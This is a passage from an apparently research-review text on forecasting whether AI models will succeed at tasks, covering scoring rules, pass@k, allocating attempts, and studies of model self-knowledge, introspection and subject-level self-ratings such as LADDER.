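The last term is the variance of correctness, meaning how much results vary when the model answers the same question again. Because c is always 0 or 1, the average of (s − c)² over many tries at one question is s² − 2sμ + μ. Subtracting (s − μ)², which is s² − 2sμ + μ², leaves μ − μ², or μ(1 − μ).

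The table checks this for a question that the model answers correctly 70% of the time.

| Stated confidence | Expected response loss | Variance of correctness | Capability loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25 | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | 0.04 |

A model that correctly states 70% still gets a response loss of 0.21, all of it due to luck. But the variance term doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the two losses differ by the same 0.21 in both rows and, on average, rank advance forecasts in the same order. Grading one attempt per task, as Kaddour and colleagues did, makes comparisons between these forecasts noisier without favoring any of them.

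The noise from grading one answer per question can change which method ranks first when two are close. Yang and colleagues simulated using one graded answer per question to choose the best of three advance estimates (a stated number, the probability of "yes" when the model is asked if it can answer, and a probe). In six of 21 combinations of model and question set, the choice sometimes differed from the method with the lowest capability loss. For gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, this happened 12% of the time on the 500 mathematics problems of MATH-500 and 6% on AIME.

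The theorem requires the same stated confidence on every try, so it doesn't cover a reviewer who reads each patch. That reviewer could get a response loss below 0.21 by stating high confidence in working patches and low confidence in broken ones.

### Predicting several attempts

A success rate for one question is useful when the model can try more than once. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k succeeds, known as *pass@k*, is

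pass@k = 1 − (1 − μ)^k

At 70% per try, four tries give a 99% chance of at least one success. Yang and colleagues used this calculation to predict pass@k for each MATH-500 question. Using the measured expected accuracy gave almost no error, as it should. The next table shows the mean squared error of two other forecasts. One comes from grading a single answer and treating the result, 1 or 0, as the success rate. The other comes from a probe trained on expected accuracy and applied before the model answers.

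| Model | Source of the forecast | 1 try | 4 tries | 16 tries | 64 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | One graded answer | 0.035 | 0.050 | 0.066 | 0.080 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Probe | 0.037 | 0.034 | 0.022 | 0.015 |
| Qwen3-8B | One graded answer | 0.054 | 0.088 | 0.125 | 0.154 |
| Qwen3-8B | Probe | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.027 | 0.013 |
| gpt-oss-20b | One graded answer | 0.024 | 0.034 | 0.040 | 0.044 |
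| gpt-oss-20b | Probe | 0.022 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.003 |

Forecasts based on a single graded answer get worse as the number of tries increases, because one wrong answer produces a forecast of zero for any number of tries, although the model may well solve the question within 64. The comparison is harsh because a reasonable forecaster wouldn't treat one failure as proof that the model would fail 64 more times. With a Beta(1,1) prior, the estimated success rate after one failure would be one in three.

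The probe's small errors at 64 tries are also less impressive than they look. A question that the model solves on only 5% of tries has a 96% chance of being solved at least once in 64, so almost any estimate above zero leads to the same forecast. The column for one try is a better test of the probe, and the probe's advantage in that column is small or absent.

Estimates for single questions can also help divide a fixed number of attempts among several questions. Yang and colleagues used a greedy method from a 2025 study by Damani and others. If the plan already includes k attempts at a question, one more attempt raises the chance of solving it by

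μ(1 − μ)^k

The greedy method gives each new attempt to the question where it would most increase the chance of success. Suppose a programmer has six attempts to divide among three bugs, which the model fixes on 90%, 50% and 5% of tries. Two attempts at each would fix 1.84 bugs on average. The greedy method makes two attempts at the 90% bug, four at the 50% bug and none at the 5% bug, and fixes 1.93 on average. Both figures assume that tests can identify a working patch.

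For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, allocating attempts by measured expected accuracy solved the most questions at every budget. The probe consistently beat an equal split, and verbalized confidence did about as well as the probe without needing access to the model's internals. Across all three models and both mathematics sets, the probe and verbalized confidence often beat the equal split, but not always. Confidence in a finished answer is of little use for allocating attempts, because getting it uses up an attempt.

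### Differences between categories and within them

The programmer can already see from a log by category that large bugs are harder than small ones. If the model's stated confidence reflects only that difference, the programmer learns nothing new by asking for it, but the usual scores can still make it look informative.

Suppose a model attempts 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, and succeeds on 90 and 40 of them. Someone who knows these success rates from a perfect log forecasts 90% for every easy task and 40% for every hard one. Pairing each of the 130 successes with each of the 70 failures gives 9,100 pairs. The forecast ranks 5,400 pairs correctly, because the success was on an easy task and the failure on a hard one. It ranks 400 wrongly, because the success was on a hard task and the failure on an easy one. The remaining 3,300 pairs are ties within a category, and each counts as half.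 The AUROC is therefore (5,400 + 1,650) / 9,100 = 0.77, even though the forecast is the same for every task in a category.

The next table compares this log with two invented models. One gives 95% confidence for every easy task and 85% for every hard one. The other gives only "high" or "low" confidence, rating 80% of its successes and 40% of its failures "high" in each category.

| Forecast | AUROC, easy tasks | AUROC, hard tasks | AUROC, all tasks |
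|---|---|---|---|
| Log by category | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Model that states 95% or 85% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Model that states "high" or "low" | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A programmer who has the log should prefer the model that states "high" or "low", because adding its statements to the log would raise the AUROC over all tasks from 0.77 to 0.85, while adding the other model's 95% or 85% would leave it at 0.77. If a study reported only the last column, the other model would look better. Studies therefore have to report discrimination within each category to show whether verbalized confidence adds anything to a track record.

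Advance estimates for individual tasks can improve more on a category's recorded success rate when the model's chance of success varies more between tasks. If the model has a 40% chance of solving each hard task, no advance estimate can improve on the recorded rate, because only luck separates successes from failures. If it always solves 40 of 100 hard tasks and never solves the other 60, a perfect advance estimate would separate the two groups completely. METR found that GPT-5 always solved some of the longer tasks and never solved others, which suggests that real categories often contain large differences of this kind.

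The figures from Yang and colleagues allow a rough breakdown of the response loss for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500. The model's overall accuracy was 83%, so always forecasting 83% would give a response loss of 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.141. About 0.054 of this is the variance of correctness on repeated tries at the same question, which no advance forecast can remove. The other 0.087 comes from differences between questions, which a good advance estimate for each question could capture.

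In practice, verbalized confidence captured little of it. The next table compares the model's stated confidence with a constant forecast equal to its accuracy on each question set, with each set treated as a category. The rank correlations show how well stated confidence and the probe ranked questions by expected accuracy. The losses for the constant forecast are approximate, especially on AIME, which has only 90 questions.

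| Model and question set | Capability loss, constant | Capability loss, verbalized | Rank correlation, verbalized | Rank correlation, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, MATH-500 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| gpt-oss-20b, MATH-500 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Olmo-3-7B, AIME | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.57 |
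| gpt-oss-20b, AIME | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.49 |

Only gpt-oss-20b's stated confidence on AIME clearly beat the constant prediction. Its confidence also ranked questions fairly well on trivia (0.67) and on GPQA, a set of hard science questions (0.58). The prompt asked the models to reason about their uncertainty before giving a probability. Yang and colleagues treat this as taking about as much compute as a full answer, so gpt-oss-20b may have worked out the answer before stating its confidence. Qwen ran with its reasoning mode off.

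Two sets of factual questions come close to the invented example. Qwen answered 60% of TriviaQA questions correctly and 3% of SimpleQA questions. If it was overconfident at every level, its average confidence was about 88% on TriviaQA and 58% on SimpleQA, so it was less confident on the harder set. But within SimpleQA, its confidence had a rank correlation of only 0.02 with expected accuracy. Pooling the two sets would produce a respectable AUROC, mostly because of the difference between the sets, which a record of past accuracy on each set would also show. At 3% accuracy there is little to rank, and the probe did no better.

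These correlations may still overstate how much stated confidence would add to a detailed log. MATH-500 covers several types of problems, and a model could rank some of them correctly just by recognizing the type. A log with finer categories would also capture the differences in success rate between types.

### When success means succeeding every time

A track record also depends on whether the model has to succeed once or reliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four close variants. Under the strictest measure, a model has to get all four variants right across repeated attempts (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

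| Criterion | Result for the five best models |
|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Right at least once in repeated tries at a family | 100% |
| Right every time across a family | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

Across all 18 models, the gap between the rates of succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The researchers built the families from prompts that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries, so the rates don't represent easy tasks in general.

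If passing a family takes four right answers to each of its four variants, a model that was right 97% of the time, with its errors spread at random, would pass only 0.97¹⁶ = 61% of families. The best models did much better than that, so their mistakes must cluster in particular families. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, which suggests keeping separate records for tasks with and without images. An error rate that looks small in a single-try record can also lead to frequent failure on long jobs. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time would fail a job with 23 independent steps about half the time.

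A model's single-try success rate on a category of tasks doesn't determine how reliable it is on repeated tries. Suppose the cheap model fixes 70% of the bugs in a category when it tries each one once.

| Why the rate is 70% | Fixed at least once in four tries | Fixed on all four tries |
|---|---|---|
| The model fixes every bug on 70% of tries | 99% | 24% |
| The model always fixes 70% of the bugs and never fixes the rest | 70% | 70% |

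If the bugs are all equally hard for the model, retrying works well, but the programmer can't rely on any single run. If the model always fixes some bugs and never fixes others, retrying wastes money, and the bugs it fails to fix should go straight to the stronger model. A log with one attempt per bug looks the same in both cases. The programmer can distinguish the two cases by running the model several times on each of a few dozen old bugs.

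## Whether a model knows its own limits better than its record shows

The main argument for asking a model about its chances is that its answer may reflect information nobody else has. Suppose a large bug involves an obscure date library. In the programmer's log, the cheap model has fixed 40% of large bugs, but the log doesn't record whether the model learned this library during training. If the model's activations differ between a library it has learned well and one it has barely seen, asking it could give the programmer a better estimate than 40%.

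The argument holds only if three things are true. The model's internal state must carry information about success that an outsider can't get from the question, the answer and the record. The model must be able to use that information when asked for its confidence, and the number it states must reflect that information.

Accurate confidence doesn't prove any of this. A model may predict failure simply because a question looks hard, and any other model could do the same. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) therefore argues that a model with special access to its own state should beat another model that has the same outside information. The other model should be about equally skilled, because a stronger one can win just by knowing the right answer. Two models rarely match exactly, so it helps to test both directions. If "A on B" is the AUROC when model A predicts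 model B's successes, then

self-advantage = ½ × [(A on A + B on B) − (A on B + B on A)]

If A is the better predictor overall, both "A on A" and "A on B" rise, and the effect cancels. The effect also cancels if B's results are easier to predict.

### Two large models predict each other

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) ran this test with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B in *Generalized Correctness Models*. Both models answered questions from MMLU, the older and easier version of MMLU-Pro. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on about 10,000 graded answers, once to predict its own results and once to predict the other's. They did this with and without showing the predictor the answer. The prediction was the probability of the word "yes", not a stated number. The table gives the AUROCs on about 3,500 new questions, and the last column applies the formula above to those AUROCs.

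| What the predictor sees | Qwen on Qwen | Llama on Llama | Llama on Qwen | Qwen on Llama | Self-advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.763 | 0.747 | 0.732 | 0.753 | +0.01 |
| Question and answer | 0.838 | 0.788 | 0.784 | 0.875 | −0.02 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no private information about their own correctness. They emphasize the accuracy of yes-or-no predictions. When the predictor did not see the answer, accuracy was 77.6% for Llama predicting itself and 78.2% for Qwen predicting Llama. This is weak evidence, because Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting "yes" would do as well. The AUROCs are more informative, and they are consistent with a very small advantage. Two pairs of smaller models also had a self-advantage of up to 0.01 when they saw only the question. An effect of that size could be chance, and it would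 hardly help anyone choose which bugs to send to a stronger model.

When the predictors saw the answers, Qwen judged the correctness of Llama's answers more accurately than that of its own. Qwen is the stronger model, so it can recognize many of Llama's mistakes, but it is likely to judge its own wrong answers correct. Five smaller models gave mixed results without fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.84 when predicting the other four and 0.79 when predicting itself, and Gemma3-4B also did worst on itself, at 0.59. Mistral-7B did best on itself, with 0.63 against 0.51 to 0.55 on the others, but its results were also the easiest for the other four models to predict. The remaining two models did neither best nor worst on themselves.

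### A predictor trained on eight models' records

If a model has no special insight into its own successes, a different model can learn to predict them from a record. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B as a correctness model, which predicts whether an answer is right from the question, the full response and the name of the model that gave it. They trained it on roughly 80,000 graded MMLU answers from eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The next table compares the correctness model with other ways to predict whether Llama3.1-8B and Gemma3-27B are right.

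| Predictor | Llama3.1-8B: ECE, AUROC | Gemma3-27B: ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.160, 0.805 | 0.160, 0.738 |
| Verbalized confidence from Qwen3-32B | 0.161, 0.833 | 0.166, 0.725 |
| Verbalized confidence from Qwen3-32B, shown five similar past results | 0.103, 0.862 | 0.119, 0.796 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on the one model's record | 0.017, 0.857 | 0.037, 0.811 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on eight models' records | 0.023, 0.890 | 0.029, 0.865 |

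The first row appears to come from Qwen3-8B judging Llama's and Gemma's answers before any training, so it is probably not either model's confidence in its own answers. The table therefore mostly shows how much the records improved an outside judge. Llama3-70B's own probability of "yes" is a better comparison for a model's view of itself. It had an ECE of 0.200 and an AUROC of 0.584, compared with 0.025 and 0.849 for the correctness model on the same answers.

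The gap was much smaller for Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model whose answers were not in the correctness model's training data. Its own probability of "yes" had an AUROC of 0.861 and an ECE of 0.074, compared with 0.877 and 0.029 for the correctness model. A strong model can therefore rank its own answers almost as well as a separate model trained to predict correctness.

Xiao and colleagues call the graded answers "history", but their correctness model uses far more than a success rate for each category. It reads each answer, so it can detect errors in individual answers. They removed its inputs one at a time to find out what it relies on. These are the AUROCs for predicting Llama3.1-8B's results.

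| What the correctness model sees | Trained on Llama's record | Trained on eight records |
|---|---|---|
| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |
| Question and answer letter | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question only | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Nothing (the same forecast every time) | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Only the "question only" row is comparable to an estimate a programmer could get before paying for an attempt. Adding the answer letter lets the correctness model check the answer against its own knowledge. The full response also gives it clues from the wording, such as hedging.

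Much of what the correctness model learned applies to any model. When the researchers withheld the name of the model that had answered, the AUROC of the version that is given the answer letter fell only from 0.852 to 0.847. The predictor is therefore partly a track record and partly a second opinion from another model. A programmer who wanted to build such a predictor would have to keep the bug reports and patches, not just a count of successes.

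The correctness model kept its ranking ability on new material but became less well calibrated. On TriviaQA, the version trained on MMLU had an AUROC of 0.896, almost the same as one trained on TriviaQA itself (0.895), but its ECE was 0.105 instead of 0.023. Recalibrating it with 5% of the TriviaQA data lowered the ECE to 0.031. Nguyen's classifier, which was given only the questions, lost most of its ranking ability on new material. The correctness model probably kept its ranking ability because it can also check answers, using facts that still apply on a new test.

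### Self-knowledge hidden by agreement

Models of similar skill mostly succeed and fail on the same questions, which can hide self-knowledge. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) make this objection to Xiao and colleagues' conclusion in *Masked by Consensus*. Using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, they trained probes to predict whether one of the models would answer a question correctly. Some probes used that model's own activations at the end of the question, while others used another model's activations on the same question.

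On full sets of questions, a model's own activations gave no reliable advantage over another model's in predicting whether it would succeed. But two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so a probe that detects when Gemma will succeed is usually right about Llama as well. Ashuach and colleagues therefore also tested the probes on only those questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On these, the model's own activations did better for factual questions in all nine combinations of model and question set, but still had no advantage for mathematics.

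The advantage on factual questions was small, closing about 5% of the gap between the other model's AUROC and a perfect score. Figures reported for a later run, which included a larger Qwen model, imply that the three smaller models' own activations had AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on the TriviaQA questions where models disagreed.

Choosing these questions also puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. Llama fails every question in the set that Gemma gets right, so any sign in Gemma's activations that Gemma will succeed is misleading about Llama. But this disadvantage exists only if Gemma's activations contain information specific to Gemma, so the result is still evidence for the first premise, at least on factual questions.

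The difference between subjects makes sense, because whether a model has stored a particular fact depends on its training, whereas the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends mostly on the problem. The advantage on factual questions was absent in the early layers and grew in the later ones, which fits the idea that it comes from retrieving a memory. The model's own state might therefore help predict success with the obscure date library, but probably not with a bug that needs a long chain of logic.

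### Models that predict their own behavior

The best-known evidence for self-knowledge is about whether a model can predict what it will say, not whether it will be right. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues asked models questions such as "What would be the second character of your response?" about prompts they had not yet answered. They fine-tuned one model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior and a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behavior. On new kinds of prompts, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behavior correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time.

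The self-advantage, calculated as before, is almost 15 percentage points. More data would probably not have removed it, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on answers from Claude, without telling it how its answers would change. Its predictions then matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time.

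Before the fine-tuning, the models predicted their own responses little better than a guesser who always picks the most common response. Even after it, they couldn't predict properties of long outputs, such as the sentiment of a movie review they would write. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user questioned it. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

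Critics say that a model's advantage over other models in predicting itself may come from similarity instead of introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) sets a stricter test, in which a model has to predict itself better than a nearly identical model can. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews the dispute, reports that critics found no advantage beyond what similarity would explain. It accepts that models have the advantage, but not that they get it by observing their own processing. For a programmer who wants a forecast, whether it is better than the alternatives matters more than how the model produces it.

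Predicting success is harder than predicting behavior, as Binder and colleagues note, because success also depends on the truth. A model may be able to work out internally that it would answer "1931" and report that the last digit is 1, but this doesn't show whether 1931 is the right year. The spread of its possible answers could still be a useful clue, since a model that might give any of six years will probably be wrong. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) found that, even without fine-tuning, models generally estimated the distribution of their own outputs better than other models did (p = 0.021). But the spread gives no warning when a model has confidently learned a false date, because the model will give the same wrong year every time.

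*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) later trained Llama and Qwen models to predict and explain their own and each other's behavior, but found that a model had no consistent advantage over the others at predicting and explaining its own behavior.

### Internal confidence changes what a model does

A model can also use its confidence without stating it, by declining to answer. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether low confidence causes a model to decline or only accompanies declining. They took Gemma 3 27B's activations on questions where it was much more confident in an answer than in declining, and subtracted its activations on questions where the margin was small. They then added this difference to the model's activations on new questions, or subtracted it. Gemma declined 66.5% of questions when pushed most strongly toward low confidence and 7.0% when pushed most strongly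 toward high confidence. About two thirds of the effect came from a shift of probability between the answers and the option to decline, and about a quarter from a change in how readily the model declined at a given level of confidence.

Confidence affects what the model does, but that doesn't make the confidence accurate. Gemma got 59.2% of its answers right when it answered only a third of the questions, and 53.7% when it answered 93%. A model that ranked every right answer above every wrong one would have answered a third of the questions without a mistake. GPT-4o did no better when it had the option to decline. It declined 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%.

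Gemma's activations just before it answered predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.59, about the same as its token probabilities. After the researchers controlled for token probability and verbalized confidence, no other information about correctness in the activations helped predict when Gemma would decline to answer. They conclude that models decline based on their confidence, not on separate internal information about whether they are right.

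### Self-assessment after training

Training a model to assess itself may produce self-knowledge that prompting can't bring out. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained small Qwen3 and OLMo2 models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a problem or delegate it. They had the model attempt each training problem five times to establish whether it could solve it, and used reinforcement learning to reward decisions that matched the results. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B chose to attempt every problem in a set of 722 Python tasks. After training on only mathematics or science, they delegated 8% to 17% of these tasks.

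The models' decisions about which problems to delegate depended on more than the category of problem. The researchers shuffled each model's decisions within each of three mathematics tests, keeping the number of delegated problems per test the same. The real decisions scored 3 to 10 points higher than the shuffled ones on macro F1. This score runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to finding the solvable and the unsolvable problems. A success rate for each test could not have produced that gain, because it doesn't distinguish between problems in the same test.

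To check whether the models had just learned which problems are hard for models in general, the researchers compared the models' decisions on the Python tasks with the success rate of another model, OLMoE-1B-7B. After accounting for OLMoE's success rate, each model's decisions still correlated with its own success rate at 0.22 to 0.32. After accounting for the model's own success rate, the correlation with OLMoE's was only 0.04 to 0.09. Delegating the problems that OLMoE failed most often worked 5 to 6 points worse than following the models' own decisions, even though OLMoE's success rates came from 32 attempts at each problem.

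This is good evidence that the decisions fit the particular model, but it doesn't show that the model has information about itself that others lack. The experiment used OLMoE only as a source of its own results and didn't have it predict Qwen's. Another model trained on Qwen's record, as in Xiao and colleagues' experiment, might have predicted Qwen's results just as well. For Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics, the trained decisions had a macro F1 of 84, against 70 for a simple probe of the same model's activations. Training can therefore make a model's output at least as informative as such a probe.

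Training a model to assess its own ability can also change that ability. When Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues fine-tuned models directly on the labels "solve" and "delegate", the models kept on average only 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science. Reinforcement learning avoided this loss. After it, about 4.5% of problems switched between solvable and unsolvable, no more than the 5.4% expected from random variation between attempts.

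### Whether self-knowledge reaches the stated number

Most of these experiments don't use verbalized confidence. Ashuach and colleagues read activations, Xiao and colleagues' self-prediction test uses the probability the model assigns to "yes", and Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues train a model to choose between two actions. A programmer who asks an ordinary model for a percentage gets none of these. Miao and Ungar found with Qwen2.5-7B that a model's activations can contain useful information that its stated number doesn't reflect.

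In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, to predict their own behavior in nine evaluations. One question was how often the models would abandon a correct answer under pressure in each of several subjects. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual rates.

| Who predicts, and about whom | Information given | Correlation |
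|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | Description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about itself | Its own past results | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | The model's past results | 0.28 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | The exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, each about itself | The exact test questions | 0.35 |

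Asking a model about itself gave no better predictions than asking it about AI agents in general. Claude Sonnet 4 may have made better use of the past results because it is stronger than some of the models it was predicting. But the models also predicted their own behavior no better when given their own results than when given another model's. On four evaluations suitable for comparing models of different sizes, the frontier models' descriptions of themselves were not significantly more accurate than those of smaller models.

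Some kinds of self-report may be improving. The survey by Liu and colleagues cites a study by Cash and Oppenheimer in which GPT-5 was about as good as people at reporting how much weight it had given to different factors in a decision, while GPT-4o was not. But a model can describe how it reached a decision without knowing whether the decision was right.

How much a model could gain from knowing its own limits also depends on how much it differs from other models. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that nearly all the reliable variation in how models handle rules in long customer-service tasks was specific to each model, compared with only about 4% of the reliable variation in accuracy across academic subjects. Models mostly do badly in the same subjects, so other models' results already show most of what a model could report about its weak subjects.

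## Whether models can judge and learn their success rate by subject

A programmer with no log could ask a model to estimate its success rate in each category, such as large bugs or database queries. After a few weeks, the programmer could show the model the results of its jobs and ask again. In *LADDER*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried both requests on 18 models, using 20 subjects from the multiple-choice test MMLU.

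Each model answered 50 questions in each of 50 sessions. After each answer, a language model playing a user replied in a sentence or two. Each user was an expert in three subjects and had instructions to confirm right answers and correct wrong ones in those subjects. In the other 17 subjects, the user accepted right answers and either accepted wrong ones or sounded unsure. A simple program then sorted the replies into positive, negative and unusable. It classed most polite follow-up questions as unusable.

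At the end of each session, the researchers compared several estimates of the model's accuracy in each subject, which used five levels of information.

| Level | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 | None: 50% for every subject |
| 1 | The model's rating of itself in each subject, without any results |
| 2 | The users' feedback, which either the model reads or a program tallies |
| 3 | An exact count of the model's right answers |
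| 4 | The exact accuracies, which the model only has to repeat |

The main measure, which Yin and colleagues call capability boundary fidelity, is a profile score:

profile score = 1 − average of |estimated accuracy − actual accuracy| over subjects

A perfect profile scores 1. The score covers subjects with at least two valid answers in the session. Two further measures distinguish a wrong overall level from wrong differences between subjects:

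bias = average of (estimated accuracy − actual accuracy)

subject-difference error = average of |(estimate − average estimate) − (actual − average actual)|

Suppose a model gets 90% of anatomy questions and 50% of formal logic questions right, but estimates 95% and 75%. Its profile score is 0.85 and its bias is 15 points. Its estimates are 20 points apart when the true rates are 40 apart, so each is still off by 10 points after the bias is subtracted, which makes its subject-difference error 10 points. Estimating 70% for both subjects would remove the bias, but raise the subject-difference error to 20 points and lower the profile score to 0.80.

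### Self-ratings without any results

The table shows the average profile score per session for six of the 18 models.

| Model | Accuracy | 50% for every subject | Self-rating | Model reads the feedback | One feedback average | Feedback count per subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 96% | 0.542 | 0.904 | 0.568 | 0.774 | 0.595 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 0.570 | 0.858 | 0.844 | 0.800 | 0.612 |
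| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 0.582 | 0.742 | 0.706 | 0.776 | 0.624 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 75% | 0.680 | 0.764 | 0.747 | 0.700 | 0.686 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61% | 0.740 | 0.670 | 0.732 | 0.715 | 0.741 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 93% | 0.562 | 0.316 | 0.414 | 0.780 | 0.598 |

Self-ratings were more accurate than a constant estimate of 50% for 14 of the 18 models, but that is an easy standard to meet when half of the models get more than 90% of the questions right. A harder test is whether the ratings capture differences between subjects. With all of a model's sessions combined, self-ratings had a lower subject-difference error than a flat estimate for only five models, and by at most one percentage point. A model that ranks its subjects correctly but exaggerates the gaps can also do worse than a flat estimate on this measure, so the ratings may still give some idea of which subjects are weak.

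DeepSeek-V4-Pro's very low score probably has little to do with self-knowledge. The model rated itself at about 25% on average, which was 68 points too low. Its subject-difference error was the same as a flat estimate's, so it seems to have given about 25% for every subject, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions. The prompt asked for an estimate "without any interaction history or task outcomes", and the model may have taken this to mean it should assume no knowledge. When Yin and colleagues asked about ten categories of MMLU-Pro, the same model rated itself at 86% on average, equal to its accuracy.

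Eight recent models rated themselves on those ten categories and had an average profile score of 0.870. GPT-5.4 rated itself between 80% and 88% in every category, but its accuracy ranged from 40% in mathematics and physics to 80% in economics and psychology. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 underestimated their accuracy by 10 to 12 points on average, whereas models usually overestimate their chances on single tasks. Using each model's overall accuracy on the test as the estimate for every category would have scored about the same as the self-ratings for three models and better for the other five, though this method has the advantage of using results from the same questions.

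Estimates for some individual tasks were much further off. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted it would get 80% of word-sorting problems right but got none of 15. The scorer required an exact string, so some of those failures may have been formatting errors. They would still be failures for a programmer whose software needs that exact format.

### What the models did with feedback

Reading the feedback from a session made self-ratings worse for 15 of the 18 models. GLM-5's score fell from 0.904 to 0.568, not far above the baseline score for answering 50% for every subject. It may have treated subjects without clear feedback as unknown and discarded a good initial estimate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.6-Plus improved, and two of those had started below the baseline.

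All 18 models repeated the supplied accuracies exactly, so their problem wasn't reporting numbers. At least two of them could also work out accuracies from a history in which every answer was correctly labeled. Yin and colleagues gave three models their results on 398 questions, about 20 per subject, and asked them for their accuracy in each subject.

| Model | Correct labels | 30% of labels flipped | Exact tally of the flipped labels |
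|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.989 | 0.715 | 0.718 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.995 | 0.760 | 0.783 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.835 | 0.886 | 0.874 |

GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro came close to an exact count when the labels were correct. When the labels were wrong, their scores were close to those of a program that treated every label as correct. If 30% of labels are wrong at random, a model that is right 90% of the time will appear to be right 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of the time.

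Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest of the three models, scored higher with flipped labels than with correct ones. It was poor at adding up the correct labels, and flipped labels pull the tally toward 50%, which does less harm when a model's accuracy is closer to 50%. The higher score is therefore not a reason to prefer incorrect feedback.

Statistical methods can correct for unreliable users. One method, adapted from research on crowdsourced labels, estimates how reliable users are inside and outside their expertise. With 30% of labels flipped, it did clearly better than the exact tally for GPT-5.5 (scoring 0.796) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (0.838), but worse than the tally for Qwen2.5-7B (0.845).

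### Why one average beat a count for each subject

For 14 of the 18 models in the main experiment, applying one feedback average to every subject gave a better profile score than keeping separate counts for each subject. The sessions contained far too little feedback for separate counts, so this result is not a good argument against keeping them.

Each session had 50 questions in 20 subjects, or two to three per subject, and only 5% to 16% of answers received a usable label, depending on the model. GPT-5.5 received about eight labels per session, about seven of them in the user's three subjects of expertise. Most of the other 17 subjects therefore had no label, and the counting method left their estimates at 50%, although GPT-5.5's overall accuracy was 93%. The overall average used a Beta(1,1) prior, so eight positive labels would give the same estimate for every subject, (8 + 1) / (8 + 2)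 = 90%, which is much closer to the model's actual accuracy.

Using the same prior separately for each subject didn't help the strong models, because the prior also starts at one half, so one positive label raises the estimate to only 67%. None of the methods shrank each subject's estimate toward the model's overall rate, which would probably have avoided most of the error.

To isolate the effect of having few labels, Yin and colleagues ran another experiment in which they gave correct labels to a random 12.5% of answers, about as many as in the main experiment. They compared the two methods on single sessions and on all of a model's sessions together.

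| Model | One average, single session | Counts, single session | One average, all sessions | Counts, all sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.725 | 0.735 | 0.869 | 0.905 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.745 | 0.714 | 0.869 | 0.915 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.768 | 0.706 | 0.912 | 0.929 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.821 | 0.688 | 0.948 | 0.954 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.817 | 0.687 | 0.942 | 0.952 |

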